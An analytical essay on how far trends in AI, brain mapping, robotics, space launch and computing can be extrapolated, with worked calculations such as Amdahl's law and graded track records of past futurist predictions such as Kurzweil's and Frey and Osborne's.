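Neuron tracing has the clearest measured gain. Google Research's PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so it learned their usual branching, curvature and proportions. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how closely the result resembles a real neuron, and the system rejects implausible joins.

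An 80-fold gain in one step doesn't make the whole map 80 times cheaper. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967, and it is now known as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share p of the total time or cost, and it becomes s times faster or cheaper, then

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a step takes a fraction p of the total time, speeding up that step can make the whole process at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. For example, eliminating a step that takes half the total time only doubles the speed.

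Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Proofreading made up at least 97% of the cost, which is about as favourable a case for AI as one could hope to find:

| Cost of a mouse brain map | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200 million | $300 million |
| Proofreading by people | $7 billion | $21 billion |
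| Proofreading after an 80-fold gain | $88 million | $263 million |
| Total before | $7.2 billion | $21.3 billion |
| Total after | $288 million | $563 million |
| Fall in total cost | 25-fold | 38-fold |

A 25-fold fall is still worth about 25 years of progress at the old pace, since the cost of mapping a neuron has historically halved every 5.3 years. But imaging would then make up more than half of the total cost, and a second 80-fold gain in proofreading would lower that total by only 30–46%.

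The gain in time is much smaller. The Wellcome estimate was up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging on 20 electron microscopes. If the other 12 years are all proofreading, and proofreading starts only when imaging ends, an 80-fold gain would shorten the project to a little over five years, about a third of the original time. Going faster would require more microscopes or a different imaging method.

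Schons thinks a mouse brain map is now possible in about five years for $100 million, although the same essay later puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions. The calculation above suggests that AI proofreading alone would lower the cost to the higher figure. Reaching $100 million also requires cheaper imaging, and the most promising method comes from chemistry. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to as much as 20 times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can show details that used to require an electron microscope. The nonprofit E11 Bio adds protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, which makes neurons easier to trace.

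These costs depend on how hard mouse neurons are to proofread. Schons also estimates about $1,000 per neuron for rodents, which comes to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. An 80-fold gain would reduce that to $875 million, and human proofreading would still be the largest expense.

Better tracing and faster computers can't supply recordings from living brains. By Schons's estimate, a single 1980s chip could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than enough for the 300 in *C. elegans*. Researchers still lack the data to set each model neuron correctly, partly because the worm won't keep still and twists into shapes that no tracking software can follow.

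At the other extreme, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The chips spent much of the time waiting for messages from one another, so faster chips alone would have helped little. The team also had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

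Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply through the whole process of building a brain emulation, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, and chemistry and physics limit how fast many of them can go. There is less sign that neuroscience helps AI. Today's language models don't copy the brain's architecture, so a complete map of the brain's wiring would not automatically improve them.

### What AI does for robots and for its own research

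Of the other three fields, robotics draws on AI most directly. Figure's robots became about four times faster at handling packages after the company moved more of their control to neural networks, though it also made other changes. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, general-purpose AI models did as well as models built for robots, though all of them failed most tasks. This suggests that progress in general AI can carry over to robotics without much robot-specific work. Nobody can yet calculate whether AI has made robots improve faster, because there is no long-running measure of robot capability.

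Physical testing would limit that rate anyway. If every new version needed a test as long as Nguyen and colleagues' 41-day one, a developer could complete fewer than nine rounds a year, even if AI designed and trained each version overnight. Simulation and smaller tests can shorten the cycle but can't replace all the slow testing.

Even in AI research, where most of the work is digital, making individuals faster speeds up overall progress by much less. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence and put the company's overall progress at about twice its earlier pace. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speedup on about 55% of the work would double the overall pace if the rest stayed unchanged.

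A survey at OpenAI also suggests a smaller gain. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep its coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to staff, this implies that the researcher thinks the agents increase output about 1.7-fold.

### Data centres in orbit

The link between AI and space launch is mostly a proposal so far. Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where solar panels can get almost constant sunlight. No one has yet measured a gain for AI, so the case depends on forecasts of launch costs. *Launch Cost per Kilogram to LEO*, an anonymous research summary and therefore weak evidence, cites a forecast of a $39 billion market by 2035. That figure assumes that Starship makes launches cheap. Under the same forecast, the market would be much smaller if costs stay above $500 per kilogram.

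When launch costs reach $500 depends on which trend continues. The University of Cambridge's central forecast puts it around 2036 or 2037. At the average pace since 1960, costs would not fall that far until the late 2060s.

SpaceX could start earlier than its customers because it would pay its own costs rather than the list price. But even its costs are probably too high now. A flight costs SpaceX about $15 million, and its rockets carried an average of 13.4 tonnes in 2025, so launching a kilogram costs it roughly $1,100.

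Cheaper launches also don't reduce the cost of building satellites. Suppose, for illustration, that an orbital data centre costs $20,000 per kilogram to build. If the launch cost fell 14-fold, from $3,868 per kilogram to the $273 forecast for 2040, the total cost would fall by just 15%. If the data centre cost $2,000 per kilogram to build, the total would fall by 61%. Builders therefore need cheap, lightweight hardware before they can benefit much from lower launch costs.

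AI and spaceflight are the one pair of trends that could, in principle, drive each other. Demand for computing would pay for more launches, and more launches would lower the cost of the next ones through Wright's law. But lowering the cost this way would require launching a lot of mass. Terzi and Nicoli estimate that since the Cold War, launch costs have fallen 44% with each doubling of cumulative payload. At that rate, going from $3,868 to $500 would take about 3.5 doublings, or at least another 300,000 tonnes on top of the roughly 30,000 launched since 2000. Terzi thinks the world's rockets could launch 32,000 tonnes a year by 2040, and even at that pace, 300,000 tonnes would take more than nine years. A fully reusable Starship could cut costs sooner, but that fall would come from a new rocket design rather than from demand for AI.

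## How long do exponential trends last?

Any forecast that extends a growth curve to 2030 or 2040 assumes that the trend will hold until then. The best-known argument that exponential trends last is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil accepted that every method of doing something follows an S-curve and eventually stalls, but argued that engineers switch to a new method with its own S-curve before that happens, so the overall trend keeps rising.

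### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil's explanation rests on two feedback loops. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, as when they design chips on computers. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work. In his model, V is the computing power that a dollar buys, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and N is total spending on computing:

V is proportional to W

yearly gain in W is proportional to N × V

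If N stays fixed, knowledge grows by a constant percentage a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If N also grows exponentially, the percentage rises every year. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth.

His evidence was the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The growth continued as builders changed technology four times, moving from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

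The curve Kurzweil fitted to these machines implies a doubling time of about 11 months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Growth is still fast, but this measure doesn't show the acceleration that Kurzweil's law predicts. The comparison is loose, because Epoch AI covers only chips and only a few years. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

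### Which points get onto the chart

Kurzweil chose 49 "famous" machines, which may bias his sample because machines often become famous for being fast for their price. The computing trend probably holds anyway, since other researchers have also found that computing sped up over the long run. His extension of the trend beyond 2000 is less reliable because he switched to a simpler kind of calculation, the kind used in neural networks, which he estimated was at least 100 times cheaper. By his own estimate, the switch was equivalent to about six years of progress.

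The selection problem is worse for Kurzweil's claim about technology as a whole. He lists milestones from the first cells through fire and the wheel to the World Wide Web, and notes that the gaps between them shrink from billions of years to a few years. But people remember recent events in finer detail. Someone writing in 1900 could have listed the railway, the telegraph and the telephone, and found the gaps shrinking towards 1900. Kurzweil also says the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, but he gives no unit that others could use to measure it.

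In computing, a new method arrived every time one was needed to continue the trend, so computing alone can't show how often that happens. In some other technologies, no new method took over. Launch costs, for example, stalled for about four decades after the Moon race, though Terzi and Nicoli's weighted average began to fall again after two decades.

### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why a forecaster usually can't tell in advance which kind of curve a technology is on. ("Sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve.) One of their examples is a quantity that grows at its full rate until it reaches half its ceiling. Its growth rate then falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the ceiling. With a doubling time of one year, it behaves like this:

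| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 64 | Ceiling of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 64 | 51 | 64 |
| 7 | 128 | 60 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 | 819 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 1,008 |

The three columns are identical up to year 5, so even perfect measurements could not distinguish them. An ordinary logistic curve differs slightly from an exponential from the start, but noise in real data hides the difference. Early data pin down the growth rate but provide almost no information about the ceiling. The reverse is true after the turning point, where growth begins to slow.

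People who fit an S-curve too early also tend to predict that growth will level off too soon and too low. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one had passed. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that fitting software flattens the curve as early and as low as its settings allow, and advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Forecasts of "peak oil" show the same bias: since the 1950s, analysts have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world production, but by 2021 output had kept rising past the predicted peaks.

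The same thing may have happened with METR's time horizons. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 best models up to November 2025. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, only months before the data ended. It fitted the horizons far more closely than METR's exponential did. But they caution against comparing the two fits directly, because they fitted the horizons themselves, which gives the newest models the most weight, while METR fitted the logarithms.

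Later models have exceeded that curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. Lee gives a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, released two months after the supposed turning point, which puts the ceiling at about six hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about twice that. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to settle the question on its own, but METR has since reported continued doubling on harder tasks.

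Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI's basic ability and one for its trained reasoning. The first curve has its turning point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026, so a slowdown might only now be starting. Ge and colleagues also prove, more generally, that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first. Its growth rate then drops as each curve flattens, and it levels off after the last one.

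This is close to Kurzweil's own view, except that the supply of methods is a fixed list instead of endless. Growth then lasts only as long as researchers keep adding to the list. Ge and colleagues don't rule that out, and they agree that no one can settle the question from the data alone.

### Testing extrapolation on the past

Researchers can't tell in advance when a trend will level off, but they can test how accurate forecasts would have been if they had assumed past trends would continue. Nagy and colleagues did this for their 62 technologies with six formulas. They found that a close fit to past data is poor evidence that a formula will forecast well. For example, the formula that combined Wright's law with Moore's law fitted the data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison.

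The differences between the remaining formulas were small, and the technology being forecast mattered about ten times as much as the formula used. Their forecast for home solar electricity, made from data up to 2009, had an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that when Wright's law is too optimistic, Moore's law usually is too.

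Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a simpler method and got a better account of the errors. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The drift is the technology's average yearly change. Unlike noise around a fixed trend line, a shock here is permanent. If a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar panels, the next forecast starts from the higher price. To forecast, they take the latest cost and extend it at the average rate of the past m years. The expected squared error, τ years ahead, is then proportional to

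τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from error in estimating the drift. With m = 5, the sum is 10 at five years and 100 at 20, so the typical error in the logarithm is about 3.2 times as large at 20 years as at five. A forecast off by a factor of 1.5 after five years would be off by a factor of about 3.6 after 20.

Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts of this kind for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, once they allowed for shocks in one year carrying over into the next. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make extrapolation useless. There is some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

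For solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, their model gives these forecasts in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Central forecast | Range with about a two-thirds chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.64–0.86 |
| 2019 | $0.45 | $0.27–0.76 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05–0.42 |

Our World in Data puts the 2019 price of panels at $0.38, or about $0.35 in 2013 dollars, which is below the central forecast but well inside the range. Under the model, there was also a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

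I'd trust these results more for ordinary technologies than for very fast ones. Only five of the 53 technologies (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) improved by more than about 12% a year. Faster technologies also had larger shocks, so their forecasts become inaccurate sooner. Most of the sample is chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, the year before the first oil shock.

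The objection about survivors also applies to this sample. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no clear improvement, including crude oil, maize and American nuclear power, whose cost had doubled or tripled. They chose which to remove using each technology's full history, so a forecaster partway through that history would not have known which ones to leave out. The test therefore shows that improving technologies tend to keep improving, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a young technology will be one of them.

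### Solar panels, airliners and transistors

Official forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. They expected the fall in its cost to slow, but it didn't. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from the large models that inform climate policy. The average projection was for the cost of solar systems to fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and none was for a fall of more than 6% a year. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year. Over a decade, a 2.6% annual fall compounds to 23%, and a 15% annual fall to 80%. Extending the old trend for panels, a fall of 10% a year, would have given 65%.

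Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Nuclear power never had the long record of falling prices that forecasters could have used for solar.

Passenger aircraft show that a trend can stop completely. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 km/h. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at roughly 950 km/h, so speed had doubled about every 14 years. Airliners today still fly at about the speed of the 707. If the trend had continued, they would fly at some 25,000 km/h in 2026, nearly as fast as a satellite.

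Growth can stop for economic reasons long before it reaches a physical limit. Jets replaced propellers, as Kurzweil's law would suggest, and supersonic airliners were the next S-curve. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, fuel bills were high, many countries banned sonic booms over land, and too few people could afford a ticket.

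The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but sustaining this trend took more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) finds that it took more than 18 times as many by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips, meaning the growth rate that a given number of researchers achieves, therefore fell 18-fold, halving roughly every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research productivity halves every 13 years.

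This result depends on treating constant percentage growth as constant output. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity would be rising rapidly. But an exponential trend requires constant percentage growth, so Bloom and colleagues use the right measure for studying how long such trends last.

Factories became more expensive too. *The real cost of sequencing* describes a rule of thumb that the cost of building a chip plant doubles about every four years. In that time the number of transistors on a chip quadruples, so if the plant makes the same number of chips, the plant cost per transistor still halves. Customers saw only falling prices, while fewer companies could afford a plant. The same paper describes Moore's law as many stacked S-curves, much as Kurzweil does, and notes that the industry planned its research around the law. The trend lasted partly because companies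 kept spending more to sustain it.

Kurzweil's model includes rising spending, which he expects to accelerate progress. In chips, however, rising effort only kept the rate of progress constant. This suggests that an exponential trend is at risk when its inputs can no longer grow exponentially.

### AI's inputs in 2026

The inputs to AI are growing at very different rates:

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
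|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading models | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Cost of a training run | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Investment by five large technology companies, 2025–26 | 1.75 times | 15 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Data-centre electricity use, forecast to 2030 | about 1.15 times | 5 years |

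The investment figure comes from the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The electricity forecast is also from the agency, and the rest come from Epoch AI.

**Rising spending** accounts for most of the growth in training compute. Spending grows 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which together give 5.2-fold growth, close to the fivefold growth in the first row. If companies stopped raising their training budgets, compute would double about every 20 months instead of every five. They can't raise them at this rate for long. A company that spent $1 billion on a training run in 2026 would have to spend $150 billion on one in 2030. The five companies in the table invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned about 75% more for 2026, so they could perhaps pay for a run that size, but not for runs that cost 3.5 times more each year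 after that.

**Chips** set a similar limit. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year and the supply of new chips about 2.5-fold, though the supply grew about sixfold in 2023. Developers can sustain this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. But at current rates, training compute would grow 625-fold from 2026 to 2030 and the supply of new chips 39-fold. A training run that used 2% of the supply in 2026 would need 32% in 2030, and all of it less than two years later.

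Longer training runs have also contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects that runs could stop getting longer, which would slow the growth of compute after 2027 unless developers make up for it with more chips. Overall, it thinks the trends in training can continue through 2030, which is arithmetically possible but leaves little room for them to continue afterwards.

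**Electricity** is the slowest input to expand. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA's November outlook projects data centres' electricity consumption will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. Consumption would be higher without delays in grid connections and shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced chip packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory.

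The IEA also tracks 93 large AI sites, whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts. Another tenfold rise would take them to 170 gigawatts in 2028. But according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), the IEA expects only 120 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030 across all data centres. Growth at these sites will therefore almost certainly slow within two years.

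If compute growth slows towards 2030, AI progress wouldn't necessarily slow by the same amount. The IEA says the electricity used per AI task is falling at a rate without precedent in the history of energy, and better algorithms can get more from the same chips. Training models to reason did this from 2024, around the time when, according to Ge and colleagues, older methods were levelling off. With slower compute growth, AI would need another such shift to a new method to stay on its current path, and past shifts don't guarantee one.

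Public evidence is scarcest for **data**. Infobae reports that METR, after 11 weeks at Anthropic, saw no sign that a shortage of data, compute or new algorithms would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. METR had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in its conclusion. Twelve months is also short compared with the roughly two years it takes to build a gigawatt data centre.

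## How accurate were past predictions of disruption?

A trend line forecasts one number, such as the price of a solar panel. Predictions of disruption cover which inventions will work, when they will arrive, and how they will affect jobs and daily life. Several people have graded old predictions of this kind. Kurzweil's have received grades from 7% to 86%, so the grading method matters a great deal.

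### Kahn and Wiener's list for 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later had eight experts grade the forecasts from 1 (remarkable and true) to 5 (baffling), and counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). About 45% passed. The experts gave their best grades to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computing, satellite television and lasers, and their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

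Kahn and Wiener had expected a much better result. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, though elsewhere in the book they denied that they were predicting anything in particular. Muehlhauser works out how confident they were from a second list of 25 innovations, which they thought less likely and would bet on at even money, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given everything on the main list a probability above 83%.

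Accuracy also varied by field. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication came true, compared with at most 50% in each of the other eight fields. The economist John Kay similarly argues that someone who in 1966 had extended past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Some of the computing forecasts were also easy to satisfy, such as "pervasive business use of computers", which has no date within the period and no threshold for "pervasive".

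### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% accuracy rate he was still quoting to Fortune (2017).

Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted phones in shirt pockets and music players clipped to a sleeve as examples. He also counted as true his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, because cameras and music players have none. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years.

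Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to independently grade Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine of them rated 42% of the predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. For the 2019 predictions, which looked twice as far ahead, volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true and 52% false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. One prediction rated false was that phone calls would include three-dimensional images so lifelike that a caller could seem to be in the room.

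These percentages depend on how the text is divided into predictions. Armstrong counted 172 predictions in the 2009 text, while Kurzweil counted 147. In one sentence, Kurzweil predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil 50% for a sentence whose main prediction had failed.

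### Karnofsky and Luu

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who hadn't been selected for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction, and commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions in their non-fiction. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports that Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. Arb put each prediction into one of three categories (right, wrong, and ambiguous or nearly right) and scored its difficulty. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average time horizon of their author's predictions. Karnofsky used only predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years.

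Asimov did best, in Karnofsky's view. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. But he also expected cars to hover a foot or two off the ground. Heinlein got one difficult prediction right out of 17. Overall, Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person might at something they hadn't worked very hard on.

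The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict after grading people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu gave Kurzweil 4 out of 59, or 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The results side by side:

| Predictions | Graded by | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | Eight experts | 45% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% |
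| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Two groups of volunteers | 42% and 30% |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | Volunteers | 24% |
| Kurzweil, various years | Luu | 7% |
| Clarke | Arb Research | 47% |
| Asimov | Arb Research | 44% |
| Heinlein | Arb Research | 32% |

Luu accuses Karnofsky of inflating the accuracy scores, partly by leaving out near misses. That omission makes only a moderate difference. If every ambiguous or nearly right prediction counts as wrong, Clarke's score falls to 40%, Asimov's to 35% and Heinlein's to 28%, still several times Luu's scores for the futurists.

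More of the gap probably comes from what each grader counts as a prediction. Luu refuses to grade a statement that something "may well" happen, because such a statement can't turn out false, and gives little credit for saying that a trend already under way will continue. Arb marked some statements of both kinds as right, including a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Luu also grades predictions as written, though one that came true for a different reason than its author gave still earned credit.

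They also disagree about how to combine the volunteers' grades. Of all the individual votes on Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, 12% were "true". Luu instead averages the votes on each prediction, and only 3 of 105, or about 3%, come out as true. Averaging also cuts the share that come out as plainly false, from 52% to 30%, because it moves any prediction the volunteers disagree about towards the middle of the scale. The lower share of true predictions therefore reflects how seldom the volunteers agreed and can't show that Kurzweil did worse.

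Luu's 7% and Kurzweil's 86% accuracy figures cover different sets of predictions. Luu graded a Wikipedia list drawn from several of Kurzweil's books because one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited that list in support of the 86%.

Karnofsky wanted to know whether forecasts of very powerful AI deserve attention, and for that purpose a hit rate of 40–50% on non-obvious predictions would be enough. He adds that recent AI forecasters have worked much harder than the three novelists did. Luu correctly objects that a hit rate for vague predictions is little evidence of how accurate precise ones will be, such as a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055. Asimov's correct prediction of phone screens is some reason to listen to people who think carefully about the future, but it doesn't justify trusting the dates they give.

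Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied one big idea to every subject. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. People with detailed knowledge of one field did better. The programmer Steve Yegge, for instance, got about half of nine predictions about computing right. But Luu chose Yegge from memory, which favours people with memorable successes.

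None of these scores has a baseline. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody polled experts in 1967 on the same 100 innovations, so we cannot tell whether 45% was better than an informed guess.

### 47% of American jobs

Forecasts about work have influenced governments more directly than predictions about gadgets. When Finland tested a basic income in 2017 and 2018, one of the experiment's designers cited a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, according to the New Statesman. The paper is best known for having estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

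Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, explain how they estimated that 47% of the workforce was in occupations with at least a 70% probability of being automatable. They showed machine-learning experts descriptions of the tasks in 70 occupations, and the experts judged whether existing technology could do every task in each one, given enough data. An algorithm then learned which features the automatable occupations shared, such as involving little negotiating or inventing, and used them to estimate the probability for each of 702 occupations.

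The figure is therefore the share of jobs in occupations that a machine could in principle take over. Osborne and Frey insist that it "wasn't even a prediction" and that they gave no timeline. But their original paper, as quoted by the European research project Technequality, described these jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". In 2020 Frey himself called the figure the "most methodologically solid prediction out there".

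Other researchers soon published much lower figures. A group at the University of Mannheim put the share at 9%. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, got an average of 14% across its members and 10% for the United States. Both started from the same 70 expert judgements but used surveys of individual workers, because people with the same job title do different tasks, some of them hard to automate.

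Osborne and Frey reply that truck drivers' tasks can't vary enough to explain a gap between 14% and 47%. They also object that the Mannheim model includes personal details, so it rates a taxi driver with a doctorate as safer from automation than one without. When they withheld some of the 70 expert judgements from the models, their own model predicted them more accurately than the OECD's. This shows how well their model reproduced the experts' opinions, but the experts could still have been wrong about the jobs.

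Employment data since then support the ranking of occupations by risk but not fears of mass unemployment. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* finds that employment grew in every country studied between 2012 and 2019, by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs* describes a US Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 11 occupations described as threatened. Employment in them grew by an average of 13.9% from 2008 to 2018, and employment of interpreters and translators grew by 49.4%.

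Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared Frey and Osborne's automation risk scores for 70 occupations with changes in American employment from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and both groups did worse than the low-risk group. Telemarketers (−51%) and switchboard operators (−47%) had the largest percentage declines. But the number of forklift and industrial truck drivers rose by 28%, although Frey and Osborne had given their jobs a 93% chance of being automatable.

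The order of the first two groups shouldn't count against Frey and Osborne. The 3% fall is a simple average over 36 occupations, so fashion models, up 131%, count as much as dishwashers. Without fashion models, the fall is about 6%, the same as in the moderate group. The pandemic also disrupted these years, and the 70 occupations were selected from the two ends of a different scale, which measures how useful AI is for each job.

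People may keep doing a job even when a machine could do it, as the example of waiters shows. Frey and Osborne's experts thought the job was safe from automation, but the algorithm classed it as automatable. Frey and Osborne considered the algorithm vindicated when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019, and people still wait tables almost everywhere.

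### Self-driving cars

Kurzweil told Fortune that his miss for 2009 was self-driving cars. Companies that were actually building them later made the same mistake:

| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people can ride in one | 2017 | Waymo, Google's sister company, began a trial with selected riders and safety drivers in 2017, and opened a driverless service to the public in 2020 |
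| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla crosses the United States by itself | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels for taxi fleets | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla launched a small service in one city in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin was off by about three years, a small error for a new technology, but he was much further off about scale. In 2026 people can order a driverless taxi in parts of several American and Chinese cities, while nearly all private cars still need a driver. Making a car that is safe in rare situations without anyone to take over is much harder than building a prototype that handles ordinary traffic, and each new city brings more rare situations.

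Few forecasters in this field have set terms in advance for judging their predictions. Lee and the journalist Ryan Avent did so in 2010 when they bet on the future of autonomous vehicles, and Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year for 32 years. In his second review, Brooks (2020) explains that he wanted to temper expectations, including that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear and that people were about to settle Mars.

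### Space colonies and brain implants

Before the first satellites, writers tended to underestimate how soon spaceflight would come. The physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed this and overcorrected. Luu recounts that O'Neill wrote in 1981 that a fleet of reusable vehicles from the 1990s could carry several hundred million people a year into space and back, and that many space colonies would exist by about 2010. Clarke had predicted in 1949 that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. NASA's cost forecasts for the Space Shuttle were also too optimistic.

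Musk said in 2017 that he hoped to land two cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and people in 2024. SpaceX launched nothing to Mars in either year and is many years behind that schedule. It has built the rocket, Starship, and begun to reuse it, but by early December 2026 it had not refuelled one in orbit, which its plan for Mars requires.

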